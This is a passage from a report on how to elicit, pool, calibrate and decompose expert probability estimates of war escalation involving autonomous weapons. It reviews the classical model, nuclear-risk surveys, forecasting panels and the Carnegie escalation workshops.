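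Availability is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1973 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman read out lists of men and women in which the less numerous sex had the more famous names. Of 99 listeners, 80 thought that sex was the more numerous. Someone estimating the risk of escalation can easily recall the flash crash of 2010 or the Soviet false alarm of 1983, but not the thousands of days on which automated systems ran without trouble, because people rarely talk about them.

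Adding detail to a question can also raise the estimates experts give. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension alone, but the typical estimates were 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension and 0.14 percent for the suspension alone. A question that describes a flash war step by step could raise estimates in the same way. Plous, however, found no significant difference between asking whether a nuclear war would occur and asking whether it would not.

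Because people handle small probabilities badly, Booker advises against asking experts for them unless the experts already think in those terms. She suggests asking for odds, rankings or comparisons instead. Hemming and colleagues prefer to ask for frequencies, for example "In how many of 1,000 such attacks would fighting kill at least 100 more people?"

### Combining the answers

Suppose four experts put the probability of escalation after a mistaken attack at 0.1, 1, 10 and 30 percent. Their mean is 10.3 percent. The median, halfway between the two middle answers, is 5.5 percent.

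A third method uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The analyst converts the four answers to odds, multiplies them together and takes the fourth root. This gives odds of about 0.026, or a probability of 2.6 percent. The table also shows what happens when one expert gives a more extreme answer.

| The four estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
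|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 30% | 10.3% | 5.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 10%, 30% | 10.3% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 60% | 17.8% | 5.5% | 3.5% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answers, so it barely changes if a low answer drops from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand. It makes sense if one of the four experts is right and nobody can tell which. The geometric mean of odds gives equal weight to tenfold differences in either direction, which suits estimates spread over several orders of magnitude. However, if even one expert answers zero, the pooled answer is zero. The median is robust to extreme answers because it ignores how extreme they are, which is a drawback if the expert who gave one knows something the others don't.

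No rule for pooling experts' estimates is right in every case, and here the choice of rule changes the answer by a factor of four. Booker would rather give decision-makers the full spread of estimates, with each expert's uncertainty, than one pooled figure.

Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can hide their disagreement. Cooke and colleagues imagine one expert who is 90 percent sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another who is 90 percent sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities they assign to each value preserves the disagreement, with most of the probability in or near the two original ranges.

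### Checking forecasts against events

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent probability to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should occur.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports the largest public test of national security officials, with 1,894 participants from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Participants estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Two minutes of training significantly reduced this overconfidence.

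These were quick answers to a survey, so careful analysis might do better. In an earlier study, analysts in Canada's intelligence service made 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and were, if anything, underconfident. The officials' results also don't justify tripling a 10 percent estimate of escalation, because whoever writes a quiz decides how many of its statements are true, and wars are much rarer than true quiz statements.

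The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. In the officials' survey, random answers would have scored 0.335 on average.

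The score works badly for rare events. Suppose the true probability of escalation is 1 percent a year. One forecaster correctly says 1 percent every year, and another says 0.1 percent. In a year without escalation, the first scores 0.0001 and the second scores 0.000001, so the worse forecast gets the better score. The chance of twenty years without escalation is 82 percent, so the second forecaster will probably still be ahead by then.

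Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking many questions that resolve within months. They can identify superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on geopolitical questions. The Good Judgment Project, a tournament with more than 2,000 participants, found such a group. Across all its forecasters, however, events rated 95 percent likely happened only about 85 percent of the time.

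A good record on tournament questions is evidence of careful reasoning and a willingness to update, but it is weaker evidence that a forecaster can estimate a risk of one in a thousand over twenty years. Tournament questions often have a usable base rate, and forecasters soon learn when they were wrong. A forecaster who can distinguish 60 percent from 70 percent may still be unable to distinguish 0.1 percent from 1 percent, and no tournament of ordinary size would reveal this.

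### Weighting experts by their answers

The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed in the 1980s, tests experts before deciding how much each one's opinion should count. Alongside the real questions, experts answer about ten test questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a median and a range that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time.

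The model scores each expert on accuracy and on how informative their ranges are. With ten questions, about one true value should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's ranges. Colson and Cooke calculate that such an expert would miss three or more values 7 percent of the time, and five or more 0.2 percent of the time.

The full accuracy score also depends on which side of the median the true values fall. If an expert is well calibrated, 5 percent of the true values should fall below the range, 45 percent between its lower end and the median, 45 percent between the median and its upper end, and 5 percent above the range. Call these expected shares *p*₁ to *p*₄ and the observed shares *s*₁ to *s*₄. For *M* questions, the analyst calculates 2*M* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ), which is zero for a perfect match. The score is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a result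 at least this large by chance.

The analyst weights each expert by the product of an accuracy score and an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight. Accuracy scores differ between experts by orders of magnitude and information scores by a factor of about three, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

Many experts score poorly on accuracy. Across 33 studies, Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of 320 experts had accuracy scores above 0.05, a common threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, seven of the nine experts received no weight in the weighted panel. The weighted and unweighted panels gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the unweighted panel's ranges were 34 percent wider on average.

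To see whether weighting improves answers to new questions, Cooke and colleagues set the weights in 49 studies using 80 percent of the test questions, then scored the panels on the rest. Weighting beat equal weights on the combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. The improvement came from narrower ranges, and the weighted panels' average accuracy score was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

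Cooke and colleagues also report that single best estimates from the weighted panels were 65 percent closer to the truth than a simple average of the experts' medians. Most of this gain comes from pooling the experts' full distributions, which gives a 46 percent improvement even with equal weights. The weighting adds about 13 percent on top of that.

Still, luck does not fully explain the differences between experts. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real average accuracy was higher than in 95 percent of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would have produced about two or three such panels.

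### Test questions for a war nobody has seen

The main objection to using this model for escalation is that no test question resembles a war between autonomous systems. Booker rejects it for nuclear deterrence on similar grounds. She thinks calibrating experts requires immediate, frequent and relevant feedback, which weather forecasters get and deterrence experts don't. She recommends weighting experts equally unless there is a good reason and a good method for distinguishing between them. Colson and Cooke themselves concede that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour, as escalation does.

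Defenders of the model reply that test questions need not closely resemble the target question. Hanea and Nane describe a study of a parasite that had only recently begun to infect an oyster species, so no data existed on the pair. The organisers used test questions about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. Hemming and colleagues add that when nobody can check the real answers, well-designed test questions are the best available evidence that experts know something useful and can express it accurately.

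An organiser could test experts on autonomous weapons by asking how often a drone misidentified vehicles in an unpublished trial, how many close encounters between rival ships a navy logged last year, or how many days passed between a drone's shootdown and the first retaliation in several lesser-known incidents. If an expert's 90 percent ranges missed half the answers, the organiser would have good reason to distrust a narrow range from that expert on escalation.

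Passing the test would be weaker evidence that an expert can judge the probability of escalation. Hanea and Nane write that researchers don't yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring subjects, and they see no reason to assume that skill at one type of task carries over to another. They also note that major applications of the model have all used continuous quantities. The version for probabilities of events has rarely been used and needs many more test questions.

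Performance weights are therefore easiest to justify for technical inputs, such as error rates, where test questions can closely resemble the quantity being estimated. For the probability that a government escalates after an attack, equal weights are easier to defend, and the organiser should publish the individual answers alongside any pooled figure.

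## What numbers have surveys and forecasting panels produced?

No published expert survey appears to ask for the probability that autonomous weapons will start or widen a war. In the closest surveys and forecasting panels, respondents estimated how AI weapons would affect a nuclear crisis, when armed forces will field certain systems, how likely a nuclear catastrophe is from any cause, and how likely AI is to cause a disaster of any kind. Most of the resulting figures are about nuclear risk.

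### Scores for AI weapons in a nuclear crisis

The survey closest to this subject is *Negative Multiplicity* by Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022), who asked 30 experts in autumn 2021 how twelve emerging military technologies would affect arms races, crises and humanitarian principles up to 2040. One of the twelve was "AI for weapons and effects". This category is wider than autonomous weapons because it includes software that helps people choose targets as well as machines that find and strike them.

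The crisis questions were about the danger that a hypothetical confrontation involving the United States, Russia and China would lead to the use of nuclear weapons. Experts rated, for example, how far each technology could enable a disarming first strike or cut the time leaders have to decide. The scale ran from 0 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very high extent"). Most questions came in pairs, so that experts could also rate how far a technology could lengthen decision time or improve information.

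On balance, the experts expected AI weapons to make a crisis less stable. They worried more about four other technologies: anti-satellite weapons, AI for information warfare, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and hypersonic missiles. They expected AI for surveillance and command to make crises more stable, which fits the argument that better warning gives leaders more time.

These scores can't be turned into probabilities. An expert could give AI weapons a 5 for shortening decision time and still think nuclear war a one-in-a-million event. Favaro and colleagues define crisis stability as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first, so a flash war that stayed conventional would fall outside that definition. They use a separate category, humanitarian principles, for whether a technology makes war more likely by making it politically easier. All 30 experts worked in Western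 Europe or North America, and they answered before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so they had seen little of the combat use known today.

### Forecasts of the preconditions

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus to forecast events that might precede a nuclear crisis between the United States and China. The institute imagined worst-case scenarios, then worked out which trends would have to combine to produce them (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues 2022, *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*). Metaculus put questions about those trends to its Pro Forecasters, who rank in the top 2 percent of the platform's users by track record. The table gives their median answers from September 2022.

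| Event | Median forecast | Latest date for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear command systems include a neural network by January 2028 | 20% | January 2038 |
| Chinese nuclear command systems include one by January 2028 | 15% | January 2038 |
| The US fields an armed uncrewed vessel | September 2025 | January 2028 |
| China fields an armed uncrewed vessel | May 2026 | January 2028 |
| US–China air or sea incident with military casualties before 2028 | 19% | January 2028 |
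| Chinese troops enter foreign or contested territory before 2028 and at least five people die | 27% | January 2028 |

As of December 2026, it is too early to score any of these questions as a "no", but a confirmed event could settle one as a "yes" at any time.

The questions on nuclear command have the latest deadline, 2038, because governments may hide the answer. A neural network counts if credible public reports confirm by then that it is an essential component in a task such as planning missile trajectories, choosing targets or just removing noise from signals. One forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that the United States would use a neural network this way and a 35 percent chance that the public would find out, for a combined probability of 21 percent. For China, the same forecaster gave 70 and 15 percent, or about 11 percent combined. The Pro Forecasters as a group also thought China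 was more likely than the United States to adopt neural networks, but their published figure for China is lower because it includes the chance of disclosure.

A "no" in 2038 would therefore be weak evidence that China had not done it. That forecaster's numbers would still imply a 66 percent chance that China had done it secretly, assuming no false reports. The same problem affects autonomous weapons that leave no logs.

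The vessel forecasts are the closest to being resolved, since both median dates have passed. To count, a vessel must be armed and fielded outside tests and exercises, and some forecasters suspected in 2022 that the United States and China each already had an unreported one. The forecasters as a group gave the United States a 25 percent chance of fielding one before May 2024 and a 75 percent chance of doing so before November 2027. They gave China a 25 percent chance of fielding one before October 2024 and a 29 percent chance of first doing so after January 2028. A first confirmed fielding today would fall in the middle of both ranges, so it would do little to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. A remotely controlled boat would also count, so the question doesn't measure autonomy.

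The question about a US–China incident has a worse defect for this purpose. It counts only incidents with military casualties, so it excludes a lost drone or a mistaken exchange of fire between uncrewed boats that hurt no military personnel. Forecasters cited the growing use of drones as a reason to expect fewer qualifying incidents. The 19 percent forecast, about 4 percent a year, therefore leaves out clashes between uncrewed systems that could start a flash war.

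A later Metaculus question, opened in May 2025, is more directly about autonomous weapons: when a G20 member will first field lethal AI weapons that work without a human in the loop. By November 2025, 17 forecasters had answered. Their median date was May 2031, with the middle half of the probability between April 2029 and July 2037, and they gave a 7.4 percent chance that it would not happen before 2050. This forecast is hard to reconcile with the likely use of the autonomous V2U drone by Russia, a G20 member. Either the forecasters expected the question's resolution to require stricter proof, or they had not caught up with recent events. With only 17 forecasters, a few newcomers could also move the median by years.

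### Nuclear catastrophe by 2045

The most thorough exercise is about nuclear war. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 experts on nuclear policy, 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They asked for the probability that incidents involving nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median answers were 5 percent for experts, 1 percent for superforecasters and 10 percent for the public. Experts and superforecasters typically spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of reasoning.

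Answers varied widely around the medians. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 1 to 18.5 percent, and the middle half of the superforecasters' ran from 0.15 to 2.3 percent. Forecasters who work together can differ even more. In March 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine, members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear strike on London in the following month. Their answers spanned six orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion. When answers differ this much, the pooled estimate depends heavily on the method used to combine them.

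These estimates can depend heavily on a participant's guesses. One participant in Williams and colleagues' survey arrived at 3.04 percent. Half of that figure came from assuming that nuclear states would have 38 new leaders over twenty years, each with a 4 percent chance of depression and, if depressed, a 1 percent chance of a breakdown that led to a launch. Doubling either guessed percentage would raise the total to 4.56 percent.

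The survey had no question about autonomous weapons. Participants with higher forecasts often mentioned new military technologies, but no question isolated how much those technologies contributed to the forecasts. Two questions concerned AI. One was whether every declared nuclear state would promise by 2030 to keep humans in control of launches. The other was about a policy under which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would agree on how to assess AI in nuclear command systems and suspend its high-risk uses.

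The median expert thought this policy would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percent, and the median superforecaster by 7 percent. Williams and colleagues told participants to count only the policy's own effects, so the median expert attributed about a fifth of the risk to dangers the policy would remove. That is the closest the survey comes to estimating AI's share of the risk, and it applies to nuclear command systems, not to weapons that choose their own targets.

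The answers about how a nuclear weapon might go off are relevant here. Williams and colleagues call a detonation inadvertent if a state launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. This is narrower than this report's definition of inadvertent escalation. An accidental detonation is one that leaders never ordered.

| Detonation before 2030, excluding tests | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Effect on experts' forecast of catastrophe | Effect on superforecasters' forecast |
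|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 1.0% | 0.5% | × 4 | × 6.7 |
| Inadvertent | 1.3% | 0.1% | × 3 | × 3 |
| Accidental | 1.0% | 0.05% | No change | No change |

Experts' and superforecasters' estimates differ by a factor of two for deliberate detonations, but by 13 for inadvertent ones and 20 for accidental ones. The two groups disagree most about false alarms and malfunctions, which are also central to the argument about autonomous weapons. A survey on those weapons could well find a wider gap between the groups than the fivefold gap on nuclear catastrophe.

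In both groups, however, the median participant would not change their forecast of catastrophe after an accidental detonation. About 15 percent of participants would lower it, reasoning that the shock would push governments to act. These answers support the view that leaders can usually contain an accident, but they are opinion, since no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident.

The background material may have influenced these answers. Williams and colleagues linked the questions to information sheets, and the one on detonations listed six published counts of nuclear close calls. The highest rate was one every two years. The lowest, which counted only cases where a government very seriously considered using nuclear weapons, was one every 24 years. A participant who started from the highest rate would have assumed twelve times as many close calls per year as one who started from the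 lowest.

### Earlier nuclear surveys

Williams and colleagues also collected earlier surveys and converted their results to a yearly risk. The last two rows give the results of their own survey, also as a yearly risk.

| Survey | Event | Respondents | Median | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Political Judgment, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts | 29% | 0.68% |
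| Expert Political Judgment, 1997 | Same | 23 non-experts | 30% | 0.71% |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 79 security experts | 20% | 2.2% |
| Project for Study of the 21st Century, 2015 | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War by 2030 | 50 security experts | 6.8% | 0.45% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Loss of at least a tenth of humanity to nuclear weapons by 2100 | 12 nuclear experts | 8% | 0.11% |
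| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Same | 88 superforecasters | 4% | 0.05% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 110 nuclear experts | 5% | 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | Same | 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% |

The figure in the 2015 row may be unreliable, because Williams and colleagues elsewhere give that survey's median as 5 percent over 25 years. That would be about 0.2 percent a year, less than half the figure in their table.

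The experts' estimates of yearly risk vary by a factor of twenty, from 2.2 percent for any nuclear attack to 0.11 percent for the loss of a tenth of humanity. Much of this variation is reasonable because bigger disasters are rarer. The superforecasters' estimates are harder to explain, because they gave about the same yearly risk to a disaster that kills at least 10 million people as to one that kills at least 800 million or so, even though the first category includes the second. The two surveys took place two years apart with different participants, which may explain part of this, but forecasters may also stop distinguishing between events once both seem very unlikely.

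In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 forecasters to write down their reasoning. Most who looked for a base rate of nuclear catastrophe settled on zero, since the bombs of 1945 killed far less than a tenth of humanity, the threshold for a catastrophe. Others counted hostile uses and got one or two in 77 years, depending on whether they treated Hiroshima and Nagasaki as separate events. Some excluded the Second World War as exceptional, which again gave zero. One team noted that the choice could change an estimate by "an order of magnitude, or even more". Forecasters who started from zero had no agreed way to turn it into an estimate, though some used the 3/*n* shortcut.

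These forecasters could draw on eight decades of nuclear history. A panel on autonomous weapons would have far less evidence and would probably disagree more.

### A major AI disaster by 2050

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the largest standing panel on AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys in which 339 experts are asked for forecasts precise enough to check. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports results from the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public.

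Forecasters most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by "autonomous or AI-assisted military systems". That last category includes both weapons that choose their own targets and software that advises commanders, and it has no separate probability.

The 62 percent is therefore, at best, a loose ceiling on the probability that autonomous weapons start a war that kills 50 people. Such a war would count as the forecast event, but the event could also be a single strike that hit the wrong barracks in an existing war and killed 50 soldiers without widening the war. A forecaster who accepts 62 percent for all such events should give a lower figure for starting a war.

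Both groups estimated that such an event, if it ever happens, has a 50 percent chance of happening by 2035 and a 25 percent chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall probability of roughly 31 percent by 2035 and 16 percent by 2031. Many more people will therefore find out within a decade whether they were right about this question than about nuclear catastrophe.

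In the same wave, experts' forecasts depended strongly on the pace of AI progress. They gave a 1 percent probability that AI will cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. They gave 5 percent if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. If forecasters don't state their assumption about progress, an estimate for autonomous weapons could be off by a similar factor. LEAP covered security and geopolitics in an earlier wave and is an obvious panel to ask directly about escalation.

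### Why waiting will not settle 5 percent against 1 percent

Suppose someone in 2024 thought the experts' 5 percent and the superforecasters' 1 percent were equally likely to be the true probability of nuclear catastrophe by 2045. The experts' forecast implies a 95 percent chance of no catastrophe, and the superforecasters' implies 99 percent. If no catastrophe happens, the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the evidence favours one forecast over the other, is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. That would move even odds to roughly 51 to 49 in the superforecasters' favour.

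It would take about 72 such periods without a catastrophe, or some 1,500 years, to reach 95 percent confidence that the superforecasters were right. A catastrophe would be far more informative, favoring the experts by 5 to 1, but would still leave a 17 percent chance that the superforecasters' lower figure was correct.

Higher forecasts are not much easier to refute. The Lugar survey's respondents gave a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and ten years passed without one. That outcome is about 1.2 times as likely under a rival forecast of 2 percent, so a reader who started out giving the two forecasts even odds would now favor the lower one by only 55 to 45.

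The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, so their record gives little reason to prefer one group's forecasts over the other's. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but both underestimated progress in AI, so armies may field autonomous weapons sooner than forecast.

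Williams and colleagues tested the forecasts indirectly by asking participants to predict the median expert's answers, because people who are good at this tend to forecast other events well. The third of experts who were worst at predicting the group's answer on catastrophe gave a median forecast of 25 percent, compared with 2 percent for the best third. This gap seems to favour the low figures, but it may also arise because people with extreme views assume that others share them. When Williams and colleagues instead scored predictions about the nearer events of 2030, the experts who did better tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe.

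Those nearer events may show sooner which group forecasts better. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that fighting between India and Pakistan would kill more than 500 people in one calendar year before 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 6.5 percent. If this happens, it will favor the experts by about 3 to 1, and if it doesn't, that will favor the superforecasters by about 1.2 to 1. But the result would test how well each group predicts war in South Asia, not how well it estimates the risk that such a war leads to nuclear catastrophe. The median superforecaster thought such fighting would leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged.

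Forecasts about autonomous weapons could be tested sooner if they gave a probability per incident. No peacetime attack by such a weapon is on record yet, but suppose one panel put the chance that such an attack escalates at 5 percent and another put it at 1 percent. After twenty independent attacks without escalation, the likelihood ratio in favor of the second panel would be (0.99/0.95)^20, or about 2.3, which would move even odds to 70 to 30.

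## Does breaking escalation into steps improve the estimate?

Decomposition means splitting an event into steps, estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the results. It makes an estimate easier to check, because readers can see which step they disagree with. There is much less evidence that it makes estimates of escalation more accurate, and a long chain of steps can produce almost any number.

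Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that an autonomous weapon's mistake starts a war next year. A weapon has to attack another state's ship by mistake, the other state has to respond with force, and the fighting has to grow until it kills at least 100 people. In this invented example, the forecaster gives the mistaken attack a 10 percent chance, an armed response to that attack a 20 percent chance, and at least 100 deaths after such a response a 15 percent chance. Multiplying the three gives 0.3 percent.

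The probability that *A*, *B* and *C* all occur is P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*). This rule is exact, so any error in the product comes from the estimates or the choice of steps.

### Why forecasters split questions

*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) summarises the case for splitting a forecast into smaller questions. People who estimate a complicated event directly have to model it in their heads, and they tend to fall back on rules of thumb that introduce bias. Smaller questions are easier to think about, and earlier research found that splitting improved accuracy in certain forecasting situations. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner consider it a key element of superforecasters' success. Splitting also lets an organiser give technical and political steps to separate panels.

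Step-by-step answers often conflict with direct ones. In April 2019, Gomez and colleagues asked 96 people to forecast whether three well-known figures would take particular actions in the next 30 days. For example, participants first gave the probability that Theresa May would call an election, then estimated her chance of success if she did and the lowest chance of success at which she would call one. Someone who thinks May has a 40 percent chance of success but would need 60 percent should consider an election unlikely. About 64 percent of participants gave at least one direct forecast that conflicted with their other answers in this way. When they could revise their forecasts, they resolved few of the conflicts.

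An organiser can't tell from those conflicts which answer was better, but would miss the conflicts entirely by asking only one kind of question. The same technique would suit escalation, because most steps toward war are decisions by an opponent. An organiser could ask whether a government would retaliate for a sunken patrol boat, and also what it would expect to gain and how sure of success it would need to be.

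### What goes wrong when people multiply

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is only reliable if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose that escalation has five steps, and that half of all crises are hostile and half are calm. Each step has a 19 percent chance in a hostile crisis and a 1 percent chance in a calm one. The average is 10 percent, and multiplying five of these averages gives 1 in 100,000. The true probability is about 1 in 8,000, roughly twelve times as high, because almost all the risk comes from hostile crises. Once the first step has happened, the crisis is 95 percent likely to be hostile, so the forecaster should estimate the second step at 18 percent, not 10.

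Forecasters can make the same mistake when they adjust a base rate. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent starts from a base probability, converts it to odds and multiplies the odds by one factor for each relevant circumstance. The system records every adjustment, so readers can check it. However, the method assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. If the base probability is 5 percent, and hostile speeches and troop movements each triple the odds, the result is 32 percent. But if one government decision produced both, the second factor counts the same evidence twice, and the answer should be closer to 14 percent.

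A recent nuclear model shows how much an independence assumption can matter. For *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Hu, Kamel and Story (2025) asked 20 experts and forecasters for the probability of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China before 2030, and the pooled answer was 1.3 percent. The group chose the deployment of US nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific as the most important risk factor and estimated how likely various crises were to cause it. Hu and colleagues combined the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which events directly affect the probability of others. In this network, the probability of a nuclear exchange is 3.4 percent with a deployment and 1.1 percent without one.

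In this network, a Chinese conquest of Taiwan raises the probability of a US deployment to 38 percent but the probability of a nuclear exchange to only 2.0 percent. The second figure is low because no arrow runs directly from the war to the exchange. If the United States deploys no nuclear weapons, the chance of an exchange in the network is 1.1 percent whether or not there has been a war over Taiwan, which is hard to believe. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may oversimplify a crisis, and offer the model as a way to compare pathways, not as a standalone estimate of the risk.

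Leaving out pathways causes a different error. A chain gives the probability of one route to war, but the total risk is the sum over all routes. Hu and colleagues deliberately modelled only the route through US deployments, leaving out cyber operations, unstable leadership and failures of early-warning systems, among others. Their published figures imply about a 9 percent chance of a deployment, so the deployment route accounts for roughly 0.3 of the 1.3 percentage points of total risk. The other 1.0 comes from futures without a deployment, which the network doesn't break down. They knew that most of the risk came from outside the deployment route because they had also asked for the total directly. Multiplying along that route alone would have given less than a quarter of the total.

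Errors in the estimates for each step also multiply. Five steps at 10 percent each give 1 in 100,000, while five at 1 percent each give 1 in 10 billion, which is 100,000 times lower. If a forecaster doubles the true probability at each of five steps, the product is 32 times too high. Errors partly cancel if some estimates are too high and others too low. In that case, a typical error of a factor of two per step becomes a factor of about five overall. But errors cancel less when the same person estimates every step, because someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the rest.

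Adding steps can also lower an estimate for no good reason. If a step with a 10 percent chance is split into two equally likely steps that must both happen, each should get about 32 percent. A forecaster who gives each one 20 percent because it sounds reasonable will end up with 4 percent.

### The Carnegie workshops

Kwong, Bartoux and Acton tried the method at three one-day workshops in 2024, described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). The workshops covered crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China, and the results are about nuclear risk, not autonomous weapons. The 36 experts included skilled forecasters, nuclear policy specialists, country specialists and a few psychologists and scientists.

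Governments already use conditional estimates of this kind. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, US intelligence agencies judged in autumn 2022 that if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson, there was a 50 percent chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Fear of such an order apparently led the United States to start a diplomatic campaign warning Russia of the consequences.

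Each workshop used four scenarios set in 2029, all beginning with 25 deaths. In one, the United States and South Korea prepare to store American nuclear warheads at a South Korean air base. North Korea fires at allied aircraft during an exercise, and the allies destroy the missile battery, killing 12 soldiers. North Korea then launches ten missiles at the base, and the four that get through kill eight South Korean and five American military personnel.

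Participants estimated how far each crisis would escalate through six thresholds. These were the opening crisis, 100 more deaths, an alert of the adversary's nuclear forces, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American use of one, and a nuclear attack by the adversary on a US state. For each scenario, every participant had to give the five conditional probabilities of moving from one threshold to the next. They could also add shortcuts, such as a jump from the opening crisis straight to an attack on a US state, which made 16 routes to the last threshold possible. Participants discussed how escalation might happen but kept their numbers private.

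In one China scenario, participants' probabilities of an attack on a US state spanned twenty orders of magnitude. The Carnegie Endowment researchers illustrate the gap by imagining that the crisis happens once every second. One participant's estimates imply an all-out nuclear war after 11 seconds on average, or a 9 percent chance per crisis, while another's imply a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe, or a chance of less than one in 10²⁰.

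Multiplication accounts for much of this gap, but not all of it. If both participants had used five equally likely steps, the first would have given each step about 62 percent and the second about 0.006 percent, which is still a difference of a factor of 10,000 per step. Some of the disagreement is less important than it looks, since people who answer 1 in 10 billion and 1 in a quadrillion probably both mean that the event won't happen. But the Carnegie Endowment researchers see a real difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 billion, because those answers could come from giving each of five steps 10 percent or 1 percent, and skilled forecasters can usually tell such probabilities apart.

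The researchers wanted to find out whether crises with North Korea are more dangerous than those with Russia or China, and whether internal events such as a change of leader are more dangerous than external ones. The estimates varied so much that no comparison came close to statistical significance.

Estimates didn't differ consistently between nuclear specialists, country specialists and forecasters, unlike in the survey by Williams and colleagues, where nuclear experts gave higher figures than superforecasters. The groups did disagree about timing. Nuclear experts generally expected a conflict to play out quickly, while most forecasters expected it to take longer and would have lowered their estimates if the organisers had set a one-year limit.

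Participants were also more confident in their estimates than in discussion. Most stressed how hard it was to predict the course of escalation. Yet on average, their estimates implied a 70 to 75 percent chance that a crisis ending in an attack on a US state would follow the one route the participant considered most likely. If all 16 routes were equally likely, that figure would be about 6 percent.

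Participants disagreed about which route was most likely, with their estimates implying between five and eight different answers in every scenario. In one North Korea scenario, one participant's estimates gave a 99.999 percent chance that an attack on a US state would come directly from the opening crisis, while another's implied that it was certain to come only after every intermediate threshold had been crossed.

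Participants' views on what would happen after the first use of a nuclear weapon varied less. In about two-thirds of cases, they thought a nuclear conflict was most likely to stop after the adversary used a nuclear weapon in the region, less likely to stop after the US used one, and least likely to reach a US state. But they were split on whether the original dispute would still matter after first use. One participant in the North Korea workshop gave all four scenarios the same probabilities of further escalation after that point. Another treated three of the scenarios almost identically before first use but gave them quite different outcomes afterwards.

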